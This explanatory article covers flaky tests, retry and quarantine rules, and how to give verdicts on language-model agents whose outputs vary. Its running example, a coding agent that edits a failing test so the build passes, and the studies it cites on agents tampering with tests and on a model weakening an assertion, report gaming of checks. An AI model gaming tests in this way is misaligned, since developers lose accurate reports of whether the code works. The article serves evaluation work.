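# Flaky tests and pass/fail verdicts for language models whose outputs vary

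## What a test verdict is, and why one prompt can give two results

A software test runs a program under known conditions, compares the result with the expected one, and gives a verdict, usually pass or fail. This works best when the program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, and most programs come close to that. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants, can answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next, even when nobody has changed anything in between. Developers use test results to decide whether to ship a new version of a model, so it matters what a "pass" means when the next attempt might have failed.

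### Test cases, runs and verdicts

The unit of testing is the test case, which consists of preconditions, inputs and expected results (glossary entry *test case* from the testing company imbus, following the ISO 29119 standard). For a program that adds up an invoice, the expected result is a number. For a language model, it is rarely one fixed string, because many differently worded answers are equally good. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for AI agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query has a range of acceptable responses. A test case for a model is therefore a fixed input or scenario together with a rule that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

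A run is one execution of a test case. Each run produces one output, which a grader marks pass or fail. The grader can be a short program, a person, or a second language model working from written criteria. The harness is the software that carries out the run. For a coding task, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the harness fetches the code, supplies the task, starts the agent, applies the agent's change, runs the tests and produces the reported number.

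The verdict is the decision that someone draws from the grades. In ordinary testing there is one run, so grade and verdict coincide and nobody needs two words. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, argue that language models force the two apart. They use "oracle", the testers' word for whatever determines correctness, and distinguish an atomic oracle, which grades a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the grades of several runs of the same test case. The way of combining depends on the requirement. If a response must follow a certain data format, they would pass the model only when no run breaks the format. If a response should be polite, a majority of polite runs may do. Each of these is a verdict rule, and the same ten grades can give a fail under the first and a pass under the second. (A verdict rule may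 also allow a third outcome, inconclusive.)

### Tests that can block a change

A regression is a change that makes a system behave worse than its earlier version. Programmers check for regressions by rerunning their old tests after every change. Continuous integration automates this. Each programmer merges work into the shared code at least daily, and every merge triggers a build, which turns the source code into a working program and runs the tests on it.

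One failing test fails the whole build. As Martin Fowler puts it in *Continuous Integration* (2024, first written in 2001), "99.9% green is still red". On the code-hosting site GitHub, a team can make certain checks required, so that collaborators cannot merge a change into the protected code until each of those checks succeeds, is skipped or comes out neutral (GitHub, *About protected branches*). Administrators are exempt unless the team applies the rule to them too. This arrangement depends on people trusting the tests, and IEEE's *Continuous integration* lists among the prerequisites a test suite "trusted enough that its verdict is acted on".

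Fowler also suggests judging a set of tests by imagining an imp who can make small changes to the code, such as commenting out a line or reversing a condition, but cannot change the tests. A good set of tests would fail whenever the imp damaged the code.

An AI coding agent is a language model in a loop that lets it read files, run commands and edit whatever it finds, including tests. Suppose a project's build fails because one test fails, and a developer asks an agent to make the build pass. The agent can repair the code, or it can rewrite the test so that the broken code passes. Either change makes the build pass. This will be the running example. The grader is a small program that compares the test before and after the run, and fails the run if the agent has edited the test.

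*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this behaviour test-oracle tampering, which includes changes to expected outputs, stored snapshots and instructions to skip a test. It also records a case in which an agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests and then wrote a new file into the project's test folder. The test case has to specify in advance whether that counts as a failure. In the running example, only a change to the existing test counts as one.

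### Why each run is a draw

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program then randomly draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next token.

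Their toy example is a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. Looking up the order has probability 0.637, escalating the case 0.202, asking a clarifying question 0.142, and denying the request 0.019. The program lays these probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a pseudo-random number, and chooses the action whose segment contains it. The agent looks up the order if the number is 0.5, which falls in the first segment, but denies the request if it is 0.99, which falls in the last. It will deny the request in about one run in fifty, even with the same model, customer and message.

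Every token in an output depends on the tokens before it, so a single different token can change the rest of the output. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at real software problems, with ten runs per problem for each set-up. Runs of the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small early differences grew into different strategies for solving it.

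The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

P(output) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each run of a prompt draws one output from a very large set of possible outputs, some that the grader would pass and some that it would fail. The temperature setting changes how probability is spread over the possible next tokens. An agent's output also depends on what tools and web pages return during the run, and the servers that run the model add some variation.

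Scores can vary widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on four scientific tasks, five times in each configuration. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished within the time limit and others did not, so one run was not enough to tell whether the agent would submit an answer.

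### Failure rate and independence

The failure rate, p, is the probability that one run of a test case fails under stated settings. In terms of the formula above, p is the total probability of the outputs that the grader would fail. The pass rate is q = 1 − p. An ordinary program with a fixed input has p = 0 or p = 1, so one run is enough to test it. A language model can have any value of p in between.

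The stated settings matter because p may change with the model version, the instructions, the temperature or the tools. Dobslaw and colleagues even treat any such change as creating a new system under test. A model's failure rate for tampering with tests is therefore specific to each scenario and configuration.

For the running example, suppose p = 0.1. This figure is invented, but Gomez (2026) measured a similar rate in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*. The study gave eight recent models nine programming problems and ran each pairing five times. The agent tampered with the test files in 35 of the 360 runs, just under 10%. This rate shouldn't be applied to everyday coding work, because Gomez chose problems whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data, and kept only models that had cheated in at least 8% of runs during screening. Cheating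 also varied widely by problem. The share of runs in which the agent either tampered with the tests or hardcoded the answers ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. It was close to zero on nine further problems with sound tests.

Two runs are independent if the result of one does not change the probabilities for the other, and their probabilities then multiply. If each run of a test case fails with probability p = 0.1, two independent runs both pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A developer who runs the test case twice will therefore see one pass and one fail with probability 0.18, or nearly one time in five.

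Keeping runs independent takes some care. If the agent edits the test in the first run and the harness doesn't restore the file, the second run starts from a build that already passes. An agent that keeps notes can reuse a trick from an earlier run, and a server fault can spoil a whole batch of runs. Giving every run a fresh copy of the project and an empty memory solves the first two problems.

When runs are independent, no run changes p. But if you don't know p, each result is still evidence about it, and therefore about future runs.

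### What one pass can show

How much you can learn from a single pass depends on what the test measures. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, while a behavioural test measures whether it tends to, which researchers often call a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model "can do" from what it "tends to do". *Best Practice* (2026), the evaluation guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, likewise separates tests of task performance from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

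The running example can be either a capability test or a behavioural test. A capability test checks whether the agent can repair the code. One genuine repair shows that it can, even after nine failed attempts, provided that the grader is sound and the agent is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, as it could on a four-option multiple-choice question. A behavioural test measures how often the agent edits the test, and one clean run is only weak evidence about that. If p is the probability that the agent edits the test in a given run, it produces a clean run 99% of the time when p = 0.01, 90% when p = 0.1 and 50% when p = 0.5. Someone who initially considered all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely should, after one clean run, still believe there is an 81% chance that p exceeds 0.1 and a 25% chance that it exceeds 0.5.

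A single failure is more informative than a single pass. It proves that p is not zero, and it is ten times as likely from an agent with p = 0.1 as from one with p = 0.01, whereas a pass barely distinguishes the two. Similarly, seeing an agent complete a task once shows that it can, but one run cannot show that a behavior is rare.

Capability comes in degrees too. A coding agent that repairs one bug in ten is not much use, and Bjarnason and colleagues criticise single-run scores because one result is a poor estimate of the probability of success. That criticism seems right. Measuring how reliably an agent repairs bugs requires repeated runs, just as behavioural testing does, because reliability is a rate. One success is enough only to show that the agent can do the task at all.

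The two kinds of test can also give opposite grades to the same run. If an agent tries for an hour, never edits the test and leaves the build broken, it fails on skill but passes on behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) examined whether models would use dangerous tools under pressure, and found that their willingness to do so was largely unrelated to their general capability. But an agent may edit the test only because it can't fix the bug, and then the failure rate on behaviour measures a mixture of skill and inclination. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, avoided this by writing questions easy enough that ability would not limit the answers. In the running example, the equivalent is a bug that the agent has already shown it can fix.

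### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A false alarm is a fail verdict on acceptable behaviour, and a missed failure is a pass verdict on unacceptable behaviour. Both definitions depend on how large a p the team has decided to accept. If a team tolerates tampering in at most one run in a hundred, an agent with p = 0.1 is far over the limit. But if the team bases its verdict on a single run, it will pass that agent nine times in ten, and each pass will be a missed failure. A second team has a person review every change to a test file and accepts a p of up to 0.2. For that team the same agent is acceptable, and the one run in ten that fails is a false alarm.

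Continuous integration makes this problem worse because its users assume that a changed verdict reflects a change in the system. If a developer rewords the agent's instructions and the failure probability p stays at 0.1, one run before the edit and one after have a 9% chance of giving a pass followed by a fail, which looks like a regression. If the new wording instead triples p to 0.3, the single run after the edit will still pass 70% of the time. A build that requires twenty independent test cases to pass, each with p = 0.1, will pass only about 12% of the time, even when nothing has changed.

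When a build fails, a developer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect, random variation in the model's output or something in the environment. Huo and colleagues compare this to a flaky test, which both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Flaky tests were a problem for software engineers well before they had language models to test.

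## What software engineers mean by a flaky test

Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, defines a test result as flaky when the test both passes and fails with the same code. The definition doesn't specify a cause or a failure rate, so it covers a test that fails every second time as well as one that fails once in ten thousand runs. With either, developers can spend hours looking for a fault that isn't there, or get used to ignoring the test and miss a real fault.

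### The main causes

The usual list of causes comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), by Luo, Hariri and colleagues. They searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". They then read 201 changes that seemed to fix flaky tests and identified the cause in 161.

Nearly half of these tests (74) did not wait properly for something still running in the background. One test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer than that to start, the test failed. The developers replaced the pause with an instruction to wait up to three minutes for the server to respond.

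Another 32 tests had other concurrency problems, in which several threads of a program ran at once and interfered with each other. In the data system Hive, for example, one thread went through a list of settings while other threads could change it. If one did, the program raised an error, which made several tests fail occasionally.

In 19 cases the result depended on the order of the tests. In Hadoop, one test wrote a file that several others read. The developers assumed that this test would run first, but JUnit, which ran the tests, doesn't guarantee an order. Such tests can pass for years and then start failing when an update changes the order, as the move from Java 6 to Java 7 did.

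Ten tests depended on the network. Some lost their connection to a remote machine, and others mishandled connections on the local machine. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), a review of 651 articles, gives the example of a test with a fixed port number, which can fail if another program is using that port.

Only four cases came from random numbers. One test drew a random one-byte number and failed only when the number was 0. A byte has 256 possible values, so the test fails about once in 256 runs if all are equally likely. Nobody can reproduce the failure at will unless the test fixes the seed.

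Eck, Palomba and colleagues added more causes in *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), including assertions whose bounds are too tight. An assertion is the line of a test that compares the result with what the developer expected. Rasheed and colleagues describe tests that train a small machine-learning model and require its result to fall within a set range, though a correct program will occasionally produce a result outside it. Parry (2021) shows a test from the PySyft project with an assertion about how long an operation takes. In these cases the program works correctly, but the test rejects a result it should accept.

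More recent studies find much the same causes in different proportions. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026), Berndt, Bach and Baltes classified 559 reports of flaky tests that developers of the database SAP HANA fixed between 2023 and 2025. They had three language models label each report five times and settled the remaining disagreements by hand. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), Schroeder, Phan and Chen classified 53 tests by hand. A dash in the table means the study reported no such category.

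| Cause | Apache projects, 2014 | Rust projects, 2025 | SAP HANA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for a background task | 46% | 34% | 9% |
| Other concurrency | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Time limit exceeded | – | – | 16% |
| Test order or poor isolation | 12% | – | 8% |
| Network | 6% | 9% | under 1% |
| Randomness | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| Check too strict | – | – | 10% |

The strict checks at SAP HANA included exact text comparisons and queries without an ORDER BY clause. A database may return the rows of such a query in any order, but the test passed only if they came back in one particular order.

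These percentages are imprecise. Berndt and colleagues found that causes overlap (a test may run out of time only on one type of machine), and they think their data under-report faults in the test infrastructure because developers mostly file problems they can fix themselves. Gruber and Fraser argue in *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) that, in general, the number of repairs may not match how often developers run into a cause. An earlier study of Python projects, which found flaky tests by rerunning them instead of counting repairs, ranked the causes quite differently. *Flaky Test Sanitisation via On-the-Fly Assumption Inference for Tests with Network Dependencies* (2022) reports that test order accounted for 59% of the flaky tests in that study, and that network and randomness accounted for most of the rest.

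### How common flaky tests are

The best-known figures come from Google in 2016, when Micco reported that about 1.5% of all test runs were flaky, that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness, and that 84% of changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. The last figure can be so high because most code changes don't break most tests, so flaky results outnumber real failures even when they are a small share of all runs. Micco also calculated that if a project has 1,000 tests that must all pass before a release, a 1.5% rate means about 15 will fail each time.

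A year later, Listfield (2017) reported in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that about 63,000 of Google's 4.2 million tests, or 1.5%, had a flaky run in the course of a week. This is much lower than 16%, probably in large part because of the shorter period, since a flaky test that fails once a year will look sound in most weeks. The share rose with test size, from 0.5% of small tests to 1.6% of medium ones and 14% of large ones in one week.

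Other organisations count the commits (saved code changes) or builds affected by flaky tests. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reports that one commit in 11 had at least one build that failed because of a flaky test. The share fell to one in 200 after GitHub introduced a system for managing such tests. TestDino's *Flaky Test Benchmark Report 2026* attributes to the software company Atlassian a 2025 finding that flaky tests caused 21% of failed main-branch builds of Jira's user interface.

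The largest recent count of flaky builds is in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026), which covers about 4.9 million builds of 1,960 open-source Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Developers reran 52,610 of these builds, and in 35,634 of those (68%) some part of the build both failed and succeeded. These flaky builds make up 0.7% of all builds, which is a minimum because a flaky build can't be identified without rerunning it. About half the projects had at least one flaky build. The count includes failed downloads and network faults as well as flaky tests.

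At the low end, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the tests of a quantum-computing library 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026, and no more than 0.17% of the tests in any release were flaky. They started every run in a clean environment and did not vary the test order or the load on the machines, so they regard their figures as lower bounds. Published studies use different units and conditions, so their figures can't show whether flakiness has become more or less common since 2016.

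### From "is it flaky?" to "how flaky?"

Half of Kim and colleagues' flaky tests failed less than about once in 1,100 runs. For a test that fails at that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure is less than 1% in ten runs and 59% in a thousand. Whether a test counts as flaky therefore depends partly on how many times somebody has run it.

Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) write in *Probabilistic Flakiness* that every real-world test is flaky to some extent, so they score how flaky each test is instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. The score is the probability that a test fails when it could have passed on the same code and in the same "state of the world", which includes things like configuration and outside services.

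Their model gives each test two numbers. The first, b, is the probability of a bad state, in which the code or the state of the world makes the test fail every time. The second, f, is the flakiness score, the probability that the test fails in a good state. If the system retries a failed test once and the state stays the same in between, three histories are possible. The table gives their probabilities, first as formulas and then for two invented tests. Test A has b = 0.05 and f = 0, and test B has b = 0 and f = 0.05.

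| History | Probability | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes at once | (1 − b)(1 − f) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fails, then passes | (1 − b) f (1 − f) | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Fails twice | b + (1 − b) f² | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Tests A and B both fail 5% of first attempts, so telling them apart requires looking at the retries. After a failure, test A never passes on retry, because something is really broken, while test B passes on retry 95% of the time.

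Nobody knows b and f, so Facebook estimates them by Bayesian inference. The method starts with a range of plausible values, calculates how probable each pair of values would make the test's recorded results, and gives more weight to the pairs that fit well. A single failure followed by a pass rules out f = 0. The method produces a distribution over possible scores, and a wide distribution means that the estimate shouldn't be trusted until the test has more results. The calculation uses results that normal testing has already produced, so it needs no extra runs. If a test fails repeatedly for a while because of a bad configuration change, its score stays near zero, as it should.

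The engineers also compared real tests with the simplest possible test written in the same framework. The simplest test was still somewhat flaky, with rates well below 1% for unit tests, which check a small piece of code, but as much as 10% in some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which check a whole product. A team whose test is no flakier than the simplest one can't reduce its flakiness further without changing the framework.

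The score f looks much like the failure rate p of a language model. Suppose the coding agent that edits a test in one run in ten starts every run from the same files. In Facebook's model, this test case has b = 0 and f = 0.1. If an earlier version had f = 0.01, the score has risen tenfold, and at Facebook a rising score leads to a repair ticket for the test's owner. But the owner has nothing to repair, because the test is working properly and the score rose when the agent became worse.

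### Where the variation sits

Facebook's score depends only on test results, so it cannot show why they vary. The cause can be the test, the environment or the system under test. HBase's two-second pause was a fault in the test. A lost connection to a remote machine is usually a fault in the environment. The unprotected list in Hive was a fault in the system under test, and it could have affected Hive's users too.

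The type of cause doesn't determine where the fault is. In Luo and colleagues' study, 10 of the 32 concurrency cases came from the product's own code and the rest from elsewhere. In 38 of the study's 161 cases, developers changed the code under test as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a real bug. More than a fifth of these flaky tests therefore led somebody to a real bug, although in some cases the bug was deterministic and only the test varied. Berndt and colleagues attributed just 6% of SAP HANA's reports to defects in the tested application, but that share may be too low because their concurrency category doesn't separate product faults from test faults.

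When several tests fail together, that is some evidence of a shared cause outside the individual tests. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Hilton (2025) analysed 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each.

Misjudging where the flakiness comes from can lead to a repair that makes the test useless. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Uber that checks whether a program makes a certain call. The program makes the call in a background task, and the test sometimes finished before the task did. When the researchers asked a language model to repair the test without showing it the program, the model changed the test to treat the call as optional. That stopped the flakiness, but the test would then pass even if the program never made the call, which is the bug it was meant to catch. The researchers'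 own tool, which also gives the model the relevant parts of the program, repaired the test by making it wait for the task.

### Whether a varying model makes a flaky test

In *evals are not flaky tests* (2025), the blogger t0yv0 argues that engineers should not treat evaluations of language models as flaky tests. Retrying an ordinary test can be reasonable if the company's own software is deterministic and the failures come from a supplier's service, because the variation is then outside the system under test. With a language model, the variation is "key and intrinsic" to the system.

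Bhardwaj (2026) takes the same view in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing AI agents. Bhardwaj calls non-determinism a "feature" of the agents under test, although engineers have traditionally treated flakiness as a defect to eliminate. Bhardwaj's tests therefore require the probability of an acceptable output to reach a chosen threshold, rather than requiring the output to equal an expected value, as ordinary tests do. A regression is a drop in that probability by more than a set margin.

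This variation is a feature when an agent repairs the same bug in several good ways. If the agent repairs the bug in nine runs and rewrites the test in the tenth, users have no reason to want that variation. But it still comes from the agent, so a test of the agent should report it.

Ordinary software can also vary from run to run, as language models do. A race condition, for example, is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If the race is in the product, the system under test itself varies, but engineers still call the test flaky. Listfield warns that when the cause is in production code, "ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug". Micco likewise warns that quarantining a flaky test could hide a real race condition.

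The objection is sound, and it shows that tests should be distinguished by where the variation arises, not by whether they test ordinary software or a language model. An ordinary test can be flaky because of the product, and a test of a model can be flaky in the old sense. Luo and colleagues point out that a program may have several correct behaviours, and a test that accepts only some of them will be flaky. A grader that accepts only one wording of a correct answer has the same fault.

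When a model samples its output, the system itself is normally the source of the flakiness, whereas it was the source in only a minority of cases in the Apache projects. Flakiness in a model is also usually harder to eliminate. In all 32 of Luo and colleagues' concurrency cases, the final repair removed the flakiness completely. Developers can retrain a model or reword its instructions to lower p, but they seldom find a single faulty line whose correction brings p to zero.

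### A rare race condition and a sandbox that times out

Suppose a race condition in a shopping app loses one order in a thousand. A test that triggers the race condition at the same rate will fail once in a thousand runs and pass on almost every retry. The test is flaky by the usual definition. By Facebook's measure it is an excellent test, with a score of 0.001, even though the bug loses a thousand orders a day if the app takes a million.

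So the failing run is correct, and 0.001 is a failure rate of the product in the same sense as p is for a model. The rate in use may differ from the rate in the test, because races depend on timing and load. But engineers can often force a race to fail by adding a delay in the right place. Luo and colleagues judged that one added delay would be enough for 63 of their 74 tests that failed to wait for a background task. Once engineers can trigger a fault on demand, they can fix it and check the fix without estimating any probability. Until then, they have to estimate how often it occurs, as someone testing a model does.

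The second case is a coding agent whose run ends because the sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, reaches a time limit. The timeout is an environmental fault if the host machine was overloaded. But the agent may have caused it by starting a command that never finishes, or the limit may be too short, which is a fault in the test. SAP had this last problem with SAP HANA, whose developers used to give each system test a time limit close to its average running time. Reports of timeouts fell sharply after SAP replaced these with a global limit in early 2024. All three causes can leave the same message in the log, so the message alone isn't enough to call the run flaky.

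A timeout can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose a test case checks whether the agent edits a test, and the sandbox stops after ten seconds. The test file is unchanged, so the grader records a pass, but the agent may not have got far enough to try editing it. If an overloaded host caused the timeout, the run is no evidence about tampering either way, and the team should leave it out of the failure rate. A team that sells the agent together with the sandbox also needs to know whether the complete product finishes its work. For that purpose the same run is a failure, because a customer on the overloaded host would have got no result either.

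## Rerunning and quarantining unreliable tests

It takes time to find out whether a timeout came from an overloaded machine or from the agent, and developers rarely investigate every failure. Usually they rerun the test and carry on if it passes. For *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, Gruber and Fraser asked 335 developers and testers how often they use each of twelve responses to flaky tests, from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Rerunning averaged 2.8. Rerunning in a different environment came second at 1.9, and no other response averaged above about 1.5.

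If a test keeps failing now and then, a team may quarantine it, so that developers still track it but it can no longer block a change. Rerunning and quarantining tests save a lot of time with ordinary software, but they can hide the behaviour that a test of a language model is meant to detect.

### Retry rules in use

Cost is one reason to rerun flaky tests. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack cloud software, cites an industrial finding that flaky tests take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time and that the cost of rerunning them was negligible by comparison.

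Many companies therefore rerun failed tests automatically. Micco explained in 2016 that Google's developers could label a test as flaky, and the system would report a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. Engineers at Facebook rank retries as their most effective tool against unreliable tests, ahead of their own flakiness score.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a more generous rule. It reruns a failed test up to five times, according to *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023). If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build through. The build fails only if a test fails all six attempts. Each of the 10,000 builds in the study contained at least one flaky test, with an average of 178, so none would have passed without the reruns.

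On GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, developers can restart a build by hand. Ge and Zhang report that 3.2% of the builds in their data had more than one attempt, but about two-thirds of those had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval, which GitHub requires in cases such as a newcomer's first contribution. Without them, the share falls to about 1.1%. Among the builds that turned out to be flaky, 29% needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed as many as 20. The median rerun build took two hours from its first start to its last finish, including any time spent waiting for somebody to restart it, compared with two minutes for other builds.

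Ge and Zhang also reran failed jobs (the separate parts of a build) up to ten times using their own tool. Of the jobs they identified as flaky, 99% passed within five reruns, which suggests that Chromium's limit is sensible. Still, when they read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns, they found that four were flaky too.

### What retrying does to the failure rate

Suppose that each attempt at a test fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that the test gets up to r attempts. The verdict is a fail only if every attempt fails:

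P(fail verdict) = p × p × … × p = p^r

P(pass verdict) = 1 − p^r

The table shows how often a test passes with one attempt, with Google's three and with Chromium's six.

| Failure rate per attempt (p) | One attempt | Three attempts | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row shows why the rule suits ordinary software. If a bug makes the test fail every time, no number of retries will hide it. The rule only delays the result. Micco gives the example of a 15-minute test that a developer's change has broken. The developer learns of the failure after 45 minutes, and must then work out whether the test is really broken or has just failed three times by chance.

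Retries also make large test suites workable. The blog post *evals are not flaky tests* calculates that a suite of 1,024 tests has a 90% chance of finishing without a random failure only if each test fails no more than about once in 10,000 runs. If each test gets three attempts, a failure rate of one in 21 runs is low enough.

The same post points out a drawback of retries. Allowing three attempts raises a test's pass rate from 0.9 to 0.999. But if somebody then changes the prompt and the single-attempt pass rate drops to 0.5, the test still passes 87.5% of the time. On average, the first fail verdict comes in the eighth build after the change. By then, other people's work may have been added, and the change responsible is harder to find.

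Retries make a fail verdict stronger evidence of a high failure rate. With a single attempt, a fail verdict is five times as likely at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.1. With three attempts, it is 125 times as likely, so a developer has good reason to take it seriously. However, fail verdicts are rare with retries, and passes provide very little information about p.

The formula p^r also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue of ordinary tests. If a network connection is down for ten minutes, three attempts within those ten minutes will all fail. Parry and Hilton found that flaky tests often fail together from a shared cause, and a cause that affects many tests at once may well last long enough to affect several attempts at the same test. Facebook's model allows for this by separating b, the probability of a lasting bad state, from f, the probability of failing in a good state.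 With r attempts, it gives:

P(fail verdict) = b + (1 − b) × f^r

As r grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only b. Engineers want this from a retry because it removes flaky failures and keeps lasting ones. But for the coding agent that edits a test in one run in ten, b = 0 and f = 0.1, so its whole failure rate is in the term that retrying removes. The independence assumption also fits the agent better than it fits most ordinary tests, since each run from a fresh copy of the project is a new draw.

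### The argument for retrying

Suppose an online shop has a test that places an order through a payment company's server. The test fails, a developer reruns it, and it passes. The developer ignores the failure, on roughly these grounds:

- The shop's software is deterministic, so a given version either handles this order correctly or doesn't.
- The failure came from outside the software, perhaps because the payment server was briefly unavailable.
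- The pass shows that the software works.

Trusting a pass on a rerun depends largely on the software being deterministic. If it always treats the same order in the same way, one sound pass shows how it will treat that order, so the earlier failure must have come from somewhere else. In practice, failures often do. Ge and Zhang examined 15 network failures by hand, and rerunning the job cleared all 15.

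But developers often assume determinism without checking it. Google's rule would almost never report the race condition in the shopping app, because a test that fails once in 1,000 runs fails three times in a row only once in a billion.

The early models for Facebook's flakiness score treated passes and failures symmetrically. In practice, the team noticed, engineers trust a pass but treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again". The team built this asymmetry into the score, but say they have no good theoretical explanation for it.

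The assumption of determinism would explain it. A slow machine or a lost connection can easily make working software fail a test, but consistently broken software passes one only through an unusual accident. Gruber and Fraser offer a similar explanation, citing an earlier finding that about 90% of flakiness comes from test code, so most flaky failures are false alarms.

Gruber and Fraser's survey also asked how often people rerun failing tests without analysing them, and how often they rerun passing tests because they suspect a hidden bug. Among the 102 respondents from BMW, the averages were 2.5 for failures and 1.5 for passes, a very clear difference. Among the 233 respondents recruited worldwide, they were 1.9 and 2.0, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only the worldwide group mentioned failures in live products as a consequence of flaky tests, and Gruber and Fraser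 suggest that this experience may lead people to recheck passes too. They warn that it is dangerous to treat flaky tests only as false alarms, because hidden bugs are rarer but do more damage.

### Why the argument fails for a behavioural test

Now suppose the coding agent edits the test in its first run. The harness retries, the agent repairs the code properly, and the team records a pass.

None of the shop's reasons apply. The agent samples its output, so its behavior can change from one run to the next. The agent, not something outside it, caused the failure by changing the file, and a second run in which it leaves the file alone doesn't undo that. The pass doesn't show that the agent is safe to use, since an agent with p = 0.5 passes half its runs.

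For this kind of test, a fail should override a pass, because one observed edit proves that the agent sometimes edits tests, whereas a pass proves little. A retry rule gives the same verdict to a single pass and to a fail followed by a pass, although the second result is more worrying. If all values of p, the chance that the agent edits tests on a given run, are equally likely at first, the chance that p is above 0.1 is 81% after a single pass and 97% after one fail and one pass. In the second case, the best single estimate of p is 0.5.

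The retry rule allows far more than an occasional edit. With three attempts, p has to reach 0.79 before the test case fails half the time. With six, it has to reach 0.89. A team is free to tolerate occasional edits, but if it wants to accept one in a hundred runs, it should state that limit and measure the rate.

Retrying does less harm in a capability test, and none when the sandbox crashed before the agent could do anything.

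Retry rules also affect how people work. Micco concedes that Google's label encourages developers to ignore flakiness until a test fails three times in a row. Roseberry (2016), in *Winning with Flaky Test Automation*, describes a similar problem on the Microsoft Office team, which at first ignored failures it had seen before. Eventually every set of tests that engineers ran before submitting code included a failure. Engineers either ignored the failures or ran everything twice and submitted their code if the same failure didn't come back. The suite's pass rate kept falling until the tests were largely useless for judging a build.

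### How quarantine works

In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38 articles by practitioners and interviewed 14 other practitioners. Seven of the articles and four of the interviewees described quarantine. Usually a developer notices that a test is flaky and quarantines it by hand.

Some large companies automate the decision to quarantine a test. Google had a tool that monitored tests for flakiness. If a test was too flaky, the tool took it off the critical path and filed a bug. At Facebook, a rising flakiness score first produces a ticket for the test's owner. If the test gets much worse, or the owner doesn't fix it in time, the system marks it as flaky and stops running it on changes that might affect it. Facebook's engineers describe this as a penalty as well as a precaution. Owners rely on their tests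 to stop colleagues from breaking their code, so they have a strong reason to fix a marked test.

A test that has only been taken off the critical path can keep running and producing results, but if the system no longer runs the test on the changes that could break it, a regression can enter the code without anyone seeing a failure. Four of Habchi and colleagues' interviewees had gone further and deleted flaky tests that they couldn't fix.

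Returning tests from quarantine gets less attention. Fuchsia, a Google operating system, has an automatic process that removes flaky tests from the queue of checks on new code. After a developer fixes a test, the process reruns it to check that it is stable before putting it back. Habchi and colleagues say that Fuchsia relies on reruns because it lacks a better method. Reruns can miss rare failures, since a test that still fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 reruns in a row.

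The interviewees had doubts about quarantine even when they used it. An engineering manager at a music company called it "a dangerous way to go" because the number of active tests can suddenly fall. An engineer at a software tools company considered it bad practice because the developer stops seeing the failures and the user gets the bug instead.

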